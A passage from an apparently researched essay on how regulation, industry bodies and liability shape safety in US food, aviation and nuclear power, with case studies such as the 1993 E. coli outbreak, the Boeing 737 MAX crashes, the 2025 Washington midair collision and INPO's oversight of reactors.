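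That year investigators in Washington State identified the restaurant chain within days, although nobody in San Diego had recognised an outbreak after a child died there in late December. The CDC, the federal disease agency, describes the investigation in *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*. On January 13 a doctor told the state's health department about a cluster of children with kidney failure. Over the following weekend investigators compared 16 patients with healthy neighbours and found that the patients had eaten at the chain. A recall began on January 18 and recovered about 270,000 hamburger patties, a fifth of the suspect batches. Healio's *Lessons in surveillance* (2012) puts the toll at 732 ill, most of them children, and four dead. It cites experts who believe the recall spared as many as 800 others.

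The CDC traced the meat to six likely slaughterhouses but could not determine which was responsible. The public could therefore blame the restaurant but not the company that had let the bacteria into the beef. Lawsuits eventually shifted some of the cost to suppliers. An encyclopedia article reproduced by doc.surf says the restaurant chain's parent company accepted $58.5 million from nine beef suppliers in 1998. It also says that the chain had cooked its hamburgers to the federal standard of 140°F instead of the higher temperature Washington State required, and that following the state rule would have prevented the outbreak.

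Jack in the Box moved faster than the courts or the government. It suspended its contracts with every patty supplier and wrote new specifications, which only two companies met, according to a case study by the USDA Economic Research Service. One of them, Texas American Foodservice, had begun work on bacterial control before the outbreak and was supplying the chain by May 1993. The chain's contracts covered its suppliers' quality-control costs. The chain also dropped slaughterhouses whose meat kept testing positive, and David Theno, its new head of food safety, recalled that contamination fell steeply each time.

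Parents of the sick children founded a campaign group, Safe Tables Our Priority, and pressed for new regulation. In September 1994 Michael Taylor, head of the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), announced that the agency would treat raw ground beef containing O157:H7 as "adulterated", which made it illegal to sell. Taylor did this by reinterpreting the existing statute, which regulators had previously applied to such things as harmful chemicals and foreign objects. A month later, according to the lawyer Marler's *My Favorite Case*, the department announced that it would test 5,000 samples from plants and shops.

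Food trade associations sued, arguing that testing was too expensive and that companies were already doing all they could. Consumer groups filed a brief on the government's side. The companies had some reason for confidence, because the judge had ruled for the industry in a similar case the year before, as Ramey (1994) reported in *Supermarket News*. In December, Judge Nowlin (1994) upheld the programme in *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy*, partly because the evidence indicated that it had already spurred companies to take more precautions. He only had to decide whether the policy was rational, so the ruling is modest evidence that the law added something to what buyers were demanding.

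For years, specialists had urged meat plants to adopt a more systematic method, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), without success. Winters (2019), reviewing the law professor Timothy Lytton's book *Outbreak*, writes that the 1993 deaths opened a "policy window" for it. In July 1996 the government made HACCP compulsory in all meat and poultry plants. It also required written sanitation procedures, tests by each plant for faecal contamination, and government tests for disease-causing bacteria (FSIS, *Key Facts*, 1996).

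### Hazard analysis in a hamburger plant

Pillsbury and NASA developed HACCP in the 1960s to keep astronauts from falling ill in space. A plant first lists what could go wrong at each step of production, then chooses its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. At Texas American, bacteria arrived on beef trimmings from many sources, and the grinder spread them through the meat. Many food factories have a step that kills bacteria, such as pasteurisation, but Texas American sold raw patties and had none, so its main control point was the quality and temperature of the incoming trimmings.

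Each control point needs a measurable limit, a way to check it, and a planned response when a reading falls outside it. Texas American rejected trimmings warmer than 40°F. It sampled trimmings at least once every 100,000 pounds, tested each 3,000-pound batch at the grinder for O157:H7, and sampled finished patties from every line throughout the day. When a supplier's meat exceeded the bacterial limits, the plant told the supplier immediately and tested more often. The last steps are to keep records and verify that the system works. Texas American's verification included swabbing cleaned equipment at random each month. The company put the cost at between a tenth of a cent and one cent per pound.

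A HACCP rule leaves each company to write its own plan and makes the government responsible for checking it, much like the middle level of Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid. This arrangement depends heavily on the limits a plant sets. Texas American's most sensitive test could detect a single bacterium in 125 grams of meat, but at that threshold the company might have had to reject 30% to 65% of its product. It chose a higher threshold that it considered low enough to rule out an outbreak or a massive recall.

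The case study found that regulation did not obviously drive Texas American's programme, and that the company often knew more than its regulators. Few competitors copied the programme, even though the company shared its methods freely, because adoption was expensive and few buyers would pay for cleaner meat. Well-known restaurant chains had reason to pay. Customers outside the chains depended more on the law, because shoppers cannot see which pack of mince has fewer bacteria.

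That law had weak sanctions for other bacteria. Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas grinder, failed the government's Salmonella tests three times, and the department tried to shut it down. In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no authority to do that, because Salmonella in raw meat did not count as an adulterant (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests*, 2001).

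### Why the fall in infections is hard to explain

E. coli contamination of ground beef kept rising until 2001, seven years after Taylor's announcement. It fell by about 80% over roughly the next decade, according to FSIS estimates quoted by Food Safety News, and E. coli infections from all foods fell by about 40%.

Several things happened around the turning point. Large processors had installed steam cabinets that kill bacteria on carcasses. In 2002 an outbreak led ConAgra to recall 18.6 million pounds of beef, and competing companies then began to share safety data at an annual meeting. An official of the cattlemen's association said that illness from anyone's beef hurt the whole industry's image, so safety "had to become a non-competitive issue". Also in 2002, the government ordered beef plants to revise their HACCP plans to deal with O157:H7. Even the earlier rise is hard to interpret,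 because FSIS had switched to larger samples and a more sensitive test in the late 1990s, which would find more contamination even if the meat had not changed.

Participants disagree about what deserves the credit. The cattlemen's official considered the 1993 outbreak more important than the declaration that E. coli was illegal. Marler, who represented victims and publishes Food Safety News, credited both the industry and Taylor's decision. Food Safety News points out that Salmonella, which was not classed as an adulterant, infected about 165 people per million, while E. coli O157:H7 infected fewer than 10. But Salmonella is common in poultry and has many other sources, so the gap does not measure the effect of the legal difference.

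Lytton doubts that anyone can settle such questions with current data. In *Foodborne illness and the struggle for food safety* (The Leading Voices in Food, 2023), he said that Americans get foodborne illness an estimated 48 million times a year, but authorities identify only about 800 outbreaks. They find the food responsible in about 300 of these, and the root cause in three or four. When he asked officials and company executives what their safety spending had achieved, they could not tell him.

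### Leafy greens: an industry agreement, then a federal rule

In September 2006, E. coli O157:H7 in bagged spinach from California made about 200 people ill and killed at least three. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most foods other than meat, told Americans to stop eating fresh bagged spinach. Every spinach grower therefore lost sales because of one contaminated field.

The industry responded in 2007 with the California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement. Joining is voluntary for handlers, the companies that buy greens from farms and ship them. But a handler that signs must buy only from farms that follow the agreement's standards on water, wildlife, manure and workers' hygiene, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. The handlers that joined ship nearly all of California's leafy greens. State inspectors audit the farms, so the agreement combines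 an industry standard with outside inspection and penalties, which such standards usually lack.

After more outbreaks, from hot peppers in 2008 and peanut products in 2009, Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011. The act's produce rule, which the FDA completed in 2015, set national requirements on many of the same subjects as the California agreement. Lytton notes that the California agreement uses government inspectors to check compliance with industry standards, while the federal law uses private auditors to check compliance with government standards.

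Lytton traces the industry's limits on bacteria in irrigation water to technical committees that trade associations set up and that included government experts. When the FDA later wrote its own rules, it consulted the same group of specialists. Consulting them gives a regulator expertise it would otherwise lack, but it also allows an error or a lenient assumption in the industry standard to pass into the law.

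The industry's scheme came sooner than the federal rule, but neither kept contaminated water off the fields. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the area around Yuma, Arizona, where growers had an agreement modelled on California's, made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal. By then the FDA had postponed the produce rule's water-testing requirements, which growers had called unworkable. In 2024 it replaced the tests for water used before harvest with a requirement that growers assess the hazards each year.

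### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

Supermarkets and food manufacturers usually ask each supplier for a certificate from a private auditor that the supplier hires. They rarely inspect all their suppliers themselves.

The Peanut Corporation of America had such certificates. In 2008 an auditor from AIB International rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The company had paid for the audit and knew the date in advance. Salmonella from the company's products made 714 people ill that winter and the following spring, and may have contributed to nine deaths. Investigators learned that the company had shipped products after tests found Salmonella in them. Kellogg had relied on the certificate, while Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and both times decided not to buy. The company's owner, Stewart Parnell, later received a 28-year prison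 sentence.

Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, hired PrimusLabs to audit it, and in July 2011 a PrimusLabs subcontractor gave the farm 96 out of 100. Within days people began to fall ill with listeria from the farm's cantaloupes, and 33 died. The auditor had noted on the first page of the report that the farm's wash water contained no disinfectant, but deducted no points because the audit did not require one.

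An auditor who disappoints a client may lose the next contract. In an Indian experiment, auditors reported more truthfully once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. This conflict of interest explains the Peanut Corporation case better than the Jensen Farms case, because an auditor without it might still have given Jensen Farms a score of 96 using the same checklist. Unlike AIB's inspectors, Nestlé's worked for the buyer and applied the buyer's own, stricter standard.

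### Do restaurant grades prevent illness?

A government can publish its inspection results and let customers act on them, rather than rely on an auditor's private report to a buyer. In 1998, after a television exposé of filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade of A, B or C to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of how disclosure can make firms safer without heavier penalties.

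Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reached a different conclusion with better hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest Salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the southern part of the state shortly before the grades appeared. As it subsided, illness fell in Los Angeles relative to northern California, and in the original comparison this looked like an effect of the grades. To test this, they ran the same analysis on other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading and found the same "effect".

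Their reanalysis removes the main evidence that grade cards reduced illness, though a smaller effect remains possible. It does not affect the finding that scores rose and customers paid attention. But higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may hesitate to deduct the point that would turn an A into a B when the owner's income depends on the grade.

### Regulation, supply chains and lawsuits as one system

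Lytton describes food safety as a stool with three legs: government regulation, companies' control of their supply chains, and liability, which includes lawsuits and the insurance that pays for them. Public pressure is not a separate leg, but publicity about an outbreak can lead to lawsuits and frighten buyers into demanding more from suppliers. Lytton's main point is that the legs depend on one another, so reformers should not ask whether government or the market protects people better. In 1993, for example, Washington's health department made both the lawsuits and the restaurant chain's new contracts possible by identifying the chain.

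He therefore argues that government should spend less on routine inspection, for which it will never have enough staff, and more on detecting and tracing outbreaks, which nobody else can do. Private auditors and liability insurers should do more of the checking. He expects insurers to push for safety as they did with fires and car accidents, and the boiler insurers described earlier are a good precedent.

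The advice on tracing is more convincing than the advice on auditors. Boiler insurers could expect a claim after an explosion, but if investigators find the root cause of only three or four food outbreaks a year, a careless supplier and its insurer have little to fear. Better tracing would change that, but until tracing improves, shifting inspection to private auditors means relying on the kind of audit that passed the Peanut Corporation and Jensen Farms.

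### Delays and withdrawals in 2025

Federal policy has since moved away from the investment in tracing that Lytton recommends. From January 2026, an FDA rule written under the 2011 law was due to require companies that handle certain foods, including leafy greens and soft cheeses, to keep records of each lot and produce them within 24 hours of a request. In 2025 the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, which the food industry had sought, and Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before July 2028. Some large retailers, including Walmart and Kroger, had already set tracing requirements for their own suppliers. In July 2025 the CDC also reduced the number of germs that states must track for its FoodNet surveillance programme to two, down from eight.

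In August 2024 the Department of Agriculture proposed to do for Salmonella what Taylor had done for E. coli. Raw chicken and turkey would have counted as adulterated if they contained both more than a set amount of Salmonella and any of the most dangerous strains. Poultry companies objected to the cost, and the department withdrew the proposal in April 2025. Salmonella makes far more Americans ill than E. coli O157:H7, but mostly in scattered cases that nobody traces to a particular company, so no single disaster has put the same pressure on the industry or the department.

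When the company responsible for an outbreak is known, the response can be quick. In 2024 listeria in Boar's Head deli meats killed ten people. Journalists obtained records showing that inspectors had repeatedly written up the company's plant in Jarratt, Virginia, for mould, insects and leaking ceilings over the previous year without stopping production. Boar's Head closed the plant and stopped making liverwurst, the product at the centre of the outbreak. Later that year, romaine lettuce made 89 people ill and killed one. The FDA closed its investigation without naming the grower or processor, saying that no contaminated lettuce remained on sale, so shoppers and other buyers could not tell from its findings which supplier to avoid.

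A recall can be ineffective even when the source of an outbreak is known. In November 2025 health agencies linked cases of infant botulism, a form of poisoning that can paralyse a baby, to formula from ByHeart, which recalled all of it. Inspectors kept finding the tins in shops for weeks, and in December the FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons.

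## Aviation: an industry that asked for regulation

Like the Chicago meatpackers, the businessmen who hoped to build an American airline industry in the 1920s asked the federal government to regulate them. At the time, anyone could build or fly an aircraft. Most Americans knew aviation from the stunt pilots who toured country fairs, some of whom died in front of the crowd, and few would buy a ticket. A careful company could do little about this alone, because passengers could not tell a safe aircraft from a dangerous one, and anyone else's crash frightened its customers too. According to an account of its origins by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now regulates American flying, industry leaders thought aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action.

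President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. It made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The first regulations came out on December 31 and included a $500 fine for failing to apply for a licence.

Regulator and industry were close from the start. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former flying instructor who sat on the board of a national aviation association, was the main author of the act and then became the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch. The FAA's biographical essay *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes how, after he left office, he chaired meetings in 1930 to decide which airlines would carry the mail. Most of the contracts went to three large companies, small operators complained, and Congress held MacCracken in contempt when he refused to testify. The act also required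 the department to "foster air commerce" while policing it, and the FAA kept the duty to promote aviation until Congress removed it in 1996.

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid one another. Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but military and civilian aircraft still answered to different authorities. After military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put one independent agency in charge of the airspace that military and civilian aircraft shared. The arrangement allowed military exceptions, which became important again in 2025.

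### Confidential reports of mistakes

Because airline crashes are rare, waiting for them is a poor way to learn about hazards. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

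In 1975 the FAA set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA reports of mistakes they make or see. Analysts remove identifying details, send the reporter back the part of the form with their name, and put the report in a public database. They also warn whoever can fix the hazard.

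In return for a report, the FAA will not fine the person who filed it or suspend their licence for the mistake, as long as they filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still put it on record, but it cannot use the report as evidence.

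The agency gives up some punishment in exchange for information, which seems a good trade where honest mistakes are common and crashes are rare. But the reports cannot measure how often a mistake happens, because people have the most reason to file when they think somebody noticed.

Later programmes collected reports from airline employees and readings from flight recorders. By 2016, a joint analysis programme drew on about 185 sources, and the airlines that volunteered data flew 99% of US air carrier operations, according to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016). The FAA had also adopted a policy of correcting honest errors cooperatively and saving penalties for reckless or repeated ones, which is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

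### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the response, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the industry faced a crisis of public confidence. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that growth in air traffic would raise the number of fatal commercial accidents from about six a year to nine by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same.

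In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and told government and industry to plan together how to meet it. This led to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which had one chair from government and one from industry. Its members included Boeing, Airbus, the airlines, unions of pilots and controllers, NASA and the Department of Defense, but no passengers' group. Each member sent someone senior enough to commit the organisation to act.

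The team first listed fatal accidents and wrecked aircraft from 1987 to 1996 and assigned each accident to one type. It began with the types that killed the most people: flying a working aircraft into the ground, crashing on approach or landing, and losing control in flight.

For the first type, analysts took ten well-documented crashes from several countries and wrote out the chain of events in each. They marked everything someone had done wrong or failed to do, including problems the official investigators had not spelled out. They then proposed remedies for each problem and scored how effective each would be, which gave them 106 possible measures.

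A second group asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations and acceptable to the public. It also asked whether members could carry out the measure on time and without a long rulemaking. The approach-and-landing analysts produced another 192 proposals. The team kept 13 projects from the two lists, covering areas such as crew training, maintenance procedures and cockpit equipment.

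The projects then competed for money, so a permanent data group ranked them. It gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In simplified form, if accident i has severity sᵢ and a set of measures would have had a chance eᵢ of preventing it, the estimated cut in risk is Σsᵢeᵢ / Σsᵢ. For example, if the measures would have had an 80% chance of preventing an accident of severity 10 and a 20% chance of preventing one of severity 2, the estimated cut is (8 + 0.4)/12, or 70%.

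CAST could not fine anyone, so it relied on members to do what they had agreed to, and on a rule against passing on another member's sensitive data without permission. Because the FAA was a member, the same agreements covered its own work, such as training controllers. By October 2007 members had completed 40 of 65 projects. The team itself estimated the plan's cost to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year.

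Private flying accounted for 98% of fatal accidents and 82% of aviation deaths from 1988 to 1997, but a parallel committee for that sector rejected the 80% target. Its goal for 2007 was 350 fatal accidents, about 20% below the forecast. GAO pointed out that the committee's interim goal of 379 a year was higher than the 354 recorded in 1999. The sector had no crisis of public confidence, probably because its crashes usually kill only a few people at a time and do not scare away other operators' customers.

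### How much of the 83% fall was the team's work

The FAA says the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it does not explain the calculation in its 2016 summary. In one part of the summary, the FAA credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and in another it credits CAST's approach alone.

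The only calculation with a published method is AeroSafety World's figure of 73% by the autumn of 2007. It uses the data group's severity scores to estimate how much of the risk in past accidents the measures would have removed. It therefore relies on experts' judgement rather than a count of crashes before and after the measures, and it leaves out hazards that were not present in those accidents.

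Crashes did become much rarer, but several things could explain that. The official baseline for the 80% target was 1994 to 1996, an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely without any action. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with new ones that had better warning systems and more reliable engines. Regulation contributed too. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to fit equipment that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew of high ground ahead. Some airlines had already begun to install it voluntarily.

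Nobody has divided the 83% among these causes, and doing so may be impossible. In 2000 only one of the five teams that had begun to act, counting those for private flying and cabin safety, had a way to tell whether its work was succeeding. GAO warned that fatal accidents were too rare to test individual safety measures. The histories support the more modest conclusion that, after a run of disasters had frightened customers, cooperation produced a ranked list of hazards and got companies to act on it without waiting for rules.

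### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The government and industry also cooperated in approving new aircraft. The government has relied on outsiders for certification work since February 1927, when it named 57 private doctors to examine pilots. The FAA long appointed individual engineers at aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise the company instead, and Boeing received that authority in 2009. Boeing then selected, paid and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and the FAA supervised them as a unit. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, under an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff.

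In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

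*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which reports an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accuses Boeing of withholding crucial facts. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let it act at low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about these changes. The FAA agreed to a request from Boeing's chief technical pilot to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

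Boeing had a financial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and presenting MCAS as a major new system would have made such training more likely to be required.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry listed several warnings but didn't mention the switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. As in 1974, the lesson of a near miss had not reached the next crew.

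The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total death toll to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so on March 13.

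The House report blames both Boeing's concealment and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributes to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that the rules were defective if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

The committee's Republicans called the report partisan and said Congress should rely on the reviews by aviation experts. One such panel, appointed by the transportation secretary, had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound. The evidence that Boeing concealed information is stronger than the evidence that it had captured the FAA. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted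 the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts can be deceived without being captured, although this is a weaker excuse for the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash.

Relatives of the dead kept the subject before Congress. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, testified to the House committee. Others brought photographs of the victims to hearings and pressed legislators to strengthen the bills. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties. The law kept delegation but made it stricter. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates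 decisions about a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft. It returned part of that work to the company in September 2025.

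### Warnings before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter on a training flight and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. It blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and for failing to review the available data or act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

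A helicopter flying the route over the river's east bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would have had about 75 feet between it and a jet landing on runway 33. In her written testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), describes a system that depended on pilots seeing one another, as it had over the Grand Canyon. The helicopter crew told the controller twice that they had the jet in sight, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

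There had been many warnings. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) counts more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Radar and other tracking data showed the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other an average of 5.6 times a month, and 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Estimates varied with the definition of a close call. In March 2025 FlightGlobal reported an early count of 15,214 "close-proximity events" in a little over three years, and the board later found that such counts conflicted.

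Few of the people who could have acted knew about these data. The Army's safety system had no record of near misses in the area, and the Army did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data. Some FAA employees feared retaliation if they raised safety problems. Local staff in a helicopter working group proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. The agency also could not show that it had carried out the annual route reviews its own orders required.

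The FAA had required airlines to run formal systems for finding and controlling hazards, but its guidance for its own air traffic organisation did not call for sharing hazard information with outsiders. Nobody with authority over the route had to respond to the evidence the voluntary programmes had collected.

### The fight over mandatory equipment

Most of the later argument in Congress was about a system called ADS-B. Aircraft in busy airspace must already have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, though certain military flights are exempt. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. Neither aircraft had ADS-B In installed, although the helicopter crew carried tablets that could display traffic.

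The safety board had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the board that the current requirements were adequate and that it would not add to them. In the board's simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and given the helicopter's direction and distance. The jet's older system gave them about 20 seconds and announced only "Traffic, traffic". Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of a mandate, says the equipment would have saved all 67 lives. Homendy testified, more cautiously, that the crew could have acted earlier.

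Families of the victims campaigned for a law with the support of the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031, and would narrow the military exemption. The Pentagon had supported the bill, but the day before the House voted it warned of "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not specify those burdens or risks.

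Many of the relatives were in Washington on February 24, 2026, when the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), almost all Democrats voted for the bill, while Republicans voted 132 to 77 against it.

House committee leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act, which covered more of the board's recommendations but was less strict about equipment. The February text required the FAA to negotiate a rule with interested parties and allowed alternatives such as portable receivers, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026). The pilots' union complained of an "industry-driven rulemaking process". Homendy said it was "flat-out wrong" to claim that the bill fully met her board's recommendations.

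In April the House passed the ALERT Act by 396 to 10. The bill as passed required collision-prevention equipment by 2031 on military aircraft other than fighters, bombers and drones, according to Shepardson, in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, still considered it too weak. FAA head Bryan Bedford said his agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA had thus come to support the equipment but was waiting for Congress, where each chamber was waiting for the other.

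The Army completed its own investigation in May, and the report became public in October after the families obtained a copy and distributed it. It recommended that Army crews receive ADS-B In data on all flights over dense cities and broadcast their position around the busiest airports. These recommendations didn't go as far as the Senate bill, but they made the military's objections harder to defend.

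On November 17, Cruz and Cantwell stood outside the Capitol with the families and announced an agreement in principle with the House to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft in busy airspace. NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision* reports that some airlines had already installed it in their newer aircraft and that many private pilots use portable receivers. Hamaad Raza, a widower, said at the announcement that he had trusted the industry blindly because of its record and had often told his nervous wife that she would be safe. That record may help explain why the board's recommendation had attracted so little public support for 17 years.

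Walsh (2026) reported the next day, in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, that the agreement left the rules for military aircraft open. According to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, the rules were still unsettled in early December, when the Army postponed its plan to resume training flights near the airport that month. If Congress does not pass a joint bill before its term ends in early January 2027, both chambers will have to start again.

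## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry bodies with and without sanctions

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team could not penalise its members and relied on them to keep their word. Two older industry bodies help to show when such trust is enough. American electric utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. INPO had several ways to penalise a member that fell behind, while Responsible Care had almost none.

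### How INPO inspects and ranks reactors

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island wanted a stricter regulator, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and produced one of the fullest accounts of how INPO works.

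In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant trained its staff and corrected its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at satisfying them. It matched the industry's salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

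INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 but does not publish the grades. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every site's grade, and any chief executive with a plant graded 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that earned a 1. About 40% of sites earned a 1, while 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4.

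Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to the plants themselves, also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover, but none has left. INPO can also suspend a member, but had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

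The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up INPO's oversight. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and told the company's chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, the lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and found the company's managers defensive. The plant's rating improved to 4 in late 1986. The NRC had similar complaints, and that November its chairman met the chief executive privately.

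On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard that essentially all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time. At least one witness said everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Others described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights.

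The oil spill commission credits INPO with prompting the shutdown. Pate gave a different account in a letter to a Philadelphia Electric director, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers without success, then went to the NRC. By then, INPO had been issuing private warnings for more than two years, and the plant had run for 15 months after receiving the lowest grade.

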